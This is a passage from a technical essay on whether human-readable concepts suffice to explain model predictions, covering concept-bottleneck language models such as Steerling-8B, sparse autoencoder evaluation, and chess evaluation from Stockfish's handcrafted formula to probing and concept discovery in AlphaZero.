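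### Training without the residual

Removing the residual ε is a better test of whether the concepts are sufficient. Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters, one with the residual and one without it. In the version without it, the score necessarily came entirely from concepts, but the loss was much higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test that asks which of four endings best continues a passage, accuracy was about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Guessing would give 25%, so the concepts alone kept only about (31 − 25)/(36 − 25) = 55% of the improvement over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual because removing it hurt performance this much.

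Some of the lost accuracy may come from how Guide Labs stores the directions of the discovered concepts. To save memory, it compresses them, which confines them all to a 256-dimensional subspace. The smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the discovered concepts can span only a small part of that space, however many concepts there are. In a related test, storing the directions in full raised the concepts' share of the score from about 80% to 90%.

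Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had earlier described a version with no residual. They trained pairs of models on the same data, one with the concept layer and one without, and the two models in each pair had almost the same accuracy on five benchmarks. They do not mention compressing the directions. If they did not, the discovered concepts could have had enough independent directions to carry nearly everything in the activations, which might explain why that version lost so little accuracy. Random words can also carry nearly everything when a bottleneck has enough of them.

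In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs also removed the residual from its 8-billion-parameter model after training, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The model had been prepared for this, because the residual was randomly switched off during part of its training. The rise in loss would be more informative than multiple-choice accuracy, but even a rise of zero would show only that the named and discovered concepts are sufficient together.

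Accuracy also doesn't indicate whether the concepts match their names. Early in training, Guide Labs often feeds the model the labelled concepts in place of its own predictions. In the smaller model, Guide Labs tried phasing out this substitution completely. Accuracy didn't change, but the concepts matched their names less well. A language model rated how well each concept's most typical tokens fit its name, and the ratings levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the substitution continued. The difference may be due to leakage, which also occurs in smaller jointly trained bottlenecks.

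### Accuracy compared with ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size from other organisations, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks before the models learned to follow instructions, and on a different set of six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
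|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Steerling-8B does better than two of the older models before instruction training, but is well behind the others. The closest model in design is LLaDA 8B, because both fill in masked tokens. LLaDA 8B leads Steerling-8B by 10 points before instruction training and by 21 afterwards.

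The concept layer may not be responsible for these gaps. Steerling-8B had much less training, and its developers concluded that they had included too little mathematics and code and had masked too much of the text in the later stages, when the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell. Correcting these mistakes in a final stage of 150 billion tokens raised every benchmark score. Because the model keeps its residual, its accuracy does not show whether the concepts alone are enough.

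Comparing models of the same basic design, trained with and without the layer, gives a fairer measure of its effect. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs across a thousandfold range of compute and concluded that the layer imposes a small, fixed penalty, though their fitted curves are not quite parallel. For models that write from left to right, loss fell with compute to the power −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. They attribute the steeper curve to the burden on the smallest models, where the concept layer holds about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The penalty therefore seems to shrink as models grow, at least over the range they tested. But these models also had a residual, so the result measures the effect of learning concepts alongside language and doesn't show how much worse a model would do with only concepts to rely on.

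### From one question to every question

A concept set is sufficient only for a particular question. The concepts that identify a spam email, for example, may not include the sender's proposed meeting time.

A set of concepts is sufficient for a collection of questions only if any two texts with the same concept profile have the same answer probabilities for every question. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions can divide texts into 2²⁰ groups, so a set sufficient for all of them needs more than a million profiles. If one of the questions is what the exact wording was, every text needs its own profile, and the concepts must preserve the whole text.

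Predicting the next token can require answering any question a person might write. Suppose a long email mentions a train at 17:45 and ends with "The train leaves at". Concepts such as "rail travel" and "departure times" would describe the topic but not the time. If they left all 96 quarter-hours of the day equally likely, a model limited to them would lose log₂ 96 ≈ 6.6 bits of information that is in the email.

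Steerling-8B has more than enough possible concept profiles to pick out a token. Choosing 32 of its named concepts and 128 of its discovered ones allows about 2¹⁷⁷⁶ combinations, or 1,776 bits, even if each concept is only on or off. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes at most 17 bits. The difficulty is finding concepts that capture the detail a question depends on and that people can still recognise.

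How much a layer must preserve also depends on its position in the model. A model that reads from left to right computes its activations for the email before it reaches the question, so an autoencoder in the middle of the model must keep any detail that a later question might need. The concept layer in Steerling-8B can preserve less because it comes after all the layers that pass information between tokens. Those earlier layers can pass along the time of the train without encoding it as a concept. The concept layer only has to keep what determines the token the model is about to produce, so its concepts explain the last step of the calculation but not how the model found the time.

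Loss averaged over many tokens can hide failures on particular questions. A 0.2-nat rise in average loss might mean that every token becomes slightly harder to predict, or that 98% of tokens are unaffected while the loss on each of the other 2%, perhaps names, dates and times, rises by 10 nats. A 10-nat rise divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000.

Reconstruction error has the same weakness. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies the substitution test to language models that fill in masked tokens. Two autoencoders raised the loss by similar amounts even where one reconstructed the activations noticeably better. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same total error and the same number of active concepts but preserve different information. In a simple case, one text activates only a "date" direction and another only a "place"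 direction, each with strength 1. One autoencoder reproduces "date" exactly and halves "place", while the other does the reverse. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one concept per text, but the first is better for questions about dates and the second for questions about places.

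## Chess: evaluation by human concepts and what it missed

Chess has a much older and better-tested set of concepts than language does. Players have been naming what matters in a position for centuries, and programmers have turned many of these concepts into formulas. Each position also has a definite result under perfect play, either a win, a draw or a loss, so the position X determines the result Y. I(Y;X|C) therefore equals H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the result that remains once the concepts C are known.

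### How Stockfish scored a position

Stockfish is a free chess engine maintained by volunteers. It searches millions of possible continuations and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. Until 2020, this function was a formula that experts wrote by hand. They tested changes on Fishtest, a shared system where versions of Stockfish play thousands of games against one another.

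The formula was mostly a sum of terms. The main ones covered material (which pieces each side has), pawn structure, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, threats, space and passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn in their way. For each term, the formula subtracted Black's score from White's and blended a middlegame value with an endgame value. Suppose White's safer king is worth 0.8 pawns in the middlegame and nothing in the endgame. Halfway between the two, it would count for 0.4 pawns in White's favor.

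This evaluation resembles a concept bottleneck with an error-free encoder, because ordinary code calculates every term exactly from the board. Any error must come from what the terms leave out or how the formula combines them.

### A network replaces the formula

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced on 6 August 2020 that the engine could now use a small neural network instead. The network's inputs are basic facts about the position, chiefly which piece stands on which square. It learned from millions of positions that had been scored by a search of moderate depth. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the engine can update the network's output without recalculating everything. Even so, Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported that the engine examined only about half as many positions per second.

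The network still played much better. It gained 92.8 points of Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, over 60,000 fast games and 89.5 over 40,000 longer ones. A lead of 92.8 points corresponds to an expected score of 63%, counting draws as half.

The developers kept the old formula in the program for five more releases without improving it. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the formula's deletion from Stockfish, calls it "probably the best of its class". By then the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than precision. The formula made up about a quarter of the code, and deleting it lowered the engine's rating by roughly 2 Elo points.

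The deletion took place in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a follow-up cleanup of the remaining code on 13 July, although the project's wiki, as quoted on Lichess, dates the deletion to August. Stockfish 16.1 was the first full release without the formula.

The gap in strength had since grown. The wiki estimate is about 250 points. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, ran Stockfish 16 with each kind of evaluation and measured a gap of 295 points.

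### How much of the gain came from missing concepts?

These figures measure the whole engine, so they do not show how much information the old terms lacked. Joerg Oster, replying to Pohl on the forum, pointed out that the developers had been tuning the search to suit the network, so the same search may have worked poorly with the old formula. The network's slower speed has the opposite effect on the comparison, since its evaluations had to make up for examining fewer positions.

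The formula was also limited because it only added its terms, like the linear predictor that could not compute the hall light's state from its two switches. For example, extra space may matter more when a player has many pieces to use it. A network that received only the old terms could learn such dependencies. Comparing it with the formula would show the loss from simple addition, and comparing it with a network that receives the whole board would show the loss from the missing information. Each version would need its own tuned search for a fair comparison.

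The new network's inputs are human concepts. Anyone who knows the pieces can check whether there is a white knight on f3. The piece positions, together with a few facts such as whose turn it is, determine the result, so they are a sufficient concept set. But people can't follow the network's calculation from those inputs to a score. Stockfish therefore gained accuracy by using many simple facts in place of a few broad judgements, and by giving up a formula that people could read.

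Some broader concepts have since returned as inputs. Stockfish 18 added features for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat features and added features for pairs of pawns. These features only restate information from the piece positions in a form that a small, fast network can use more easily. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points and Stockfish 19 up to 44, but each release also included other improvements.

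### Reading human concepts from AlphaZero

A network can also learn human concepts without being given them. AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network estimates the result of the game and gives each possible move a probability, and a search uses both to choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether human concepts could be read from this network.

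The researchers used the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict its value from the activations of one layer, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, then tested the probes on 30,000 other positions. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network.

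Probes could predict many concepts from the network's activations with high but imperfect accuracy. In a longer first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that a probe explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score after ten layers. Some concepts about pawns were hard or impossible to predict, perhaps because the researchers limited how many activations each probe could use.

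Among the largest errors for the total score, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's formula does not need to account for an exchange in progress, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network benefits from looking a little further ahead. What an evaluation must include therefore depends on what the search will find anyway.

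Probing tests whether AlphaZero's network contains the human concepts. Even if every probe were perfect, the network's evaluation could still depend on much that those concepts don't capture.

McGrath and colleagues partly addressed completeness by predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the weights settled close to the pieces' conventional values. When they used six broader terms from Stockfish, material became important early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight later. These weights show which terms vary with AlphaZero's evaluation, but not how much of it the terms leave unexplained.

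The human concepts seemed to leave out a lot. The accuracy of most probes stopped rising, or fell, in the later layers, and the researchers concluded that the concepts described only the earlier layers. When they broke the later activations down into recurring patterns, they could not explain most of the patterns.

### Searching for concepts absent from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts among those patterns. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others its search had rejected.

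They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same step of a chosen and a rejected continuation, they looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. As written, the condition also allows v = 0, so a working version needs a minimum difference between the two sides.

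To decide where to search, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, then counted the independent directions spanned by AlphaZero's activations on each set. In the last shared layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. The raw inputs spanned nearly equal numbers, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that human games lack, but a new direction may not be a meaningful concept.

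The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept, and this removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less.

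A second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from k directions found in human games, and again from k directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter is relative, so a concept with an error of 0.31 from human games and 0.30 from AlphaZero's would pass, although human games express it almost as well. A pattern may also be rare in games because players know about it and avoid it.

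### Four grandmasters try the puzzles

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. In an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's strongest players. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, without names or descriptions.

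They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
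| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the 13 results (eight increases, three with no change and two decreases, for a net gain of 11 puzzles) imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still about 2.7 times that minimum, which is reasonable evidence of improvement, but the results come from only four people and are not fully independent.

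It is less clear what the players learned. They may simply have learned to look for surprising, quiet moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for such moves and are therefore harder to influence in this way. The study included a comparison with random training positions for the student networks, but not for the grandmasters. Teaching a player some concepts and testing them on others would be one way to separate the explanations. If the player improved just as much on the untaught concepts, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

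Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero's move forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that it was the wrong practical choice, because other moves kept some winning chances without any risk. In another puzzle, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move but missed an important queen move later in the plan. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

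### Ideas to learn and moves to calculate

Some of AlphaZero's plans seem to contain ideas that players can learn. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. Players may still learn to recognise the pattern from examples before anyone finds a good name for it.

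A named concept may also leave out the detail that decides the game. In another puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The two positions differ only in whether that pawn stands on h6 or h7. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White with a better position if the pawn is on h6 but a lost one if it is on h7.

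Players already know the idea of provoking a weakness in front of the king. It is harder to work out whether that weakness justifies giving up a queen in this position. A player can easily say where the pawn is, but can only see how much it matters by calculating the moves that follow.

Schut and colleagues give a similar example in which AlphaZero moves its queen to a distant corner and leaves its king open to attack. The move works because of a knight sacrifice two moves later. The grandmaster had worried about keeping the queens on the board, and called the idea behind the sacrifice hard to spot. AlphaZero also relies on search to find such moves, and the researchers note that people cannot acquire its computing capacity.

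A new concept can reduce H(Y|C) across many positions if people can recognise it on the board. A rule about this knight sacrifice would help in very few positions, and a complete list of such rules would be too long to learn. One could instead add the single concept "the sacrifice works", but checking it would require the same calculation as finding the move.
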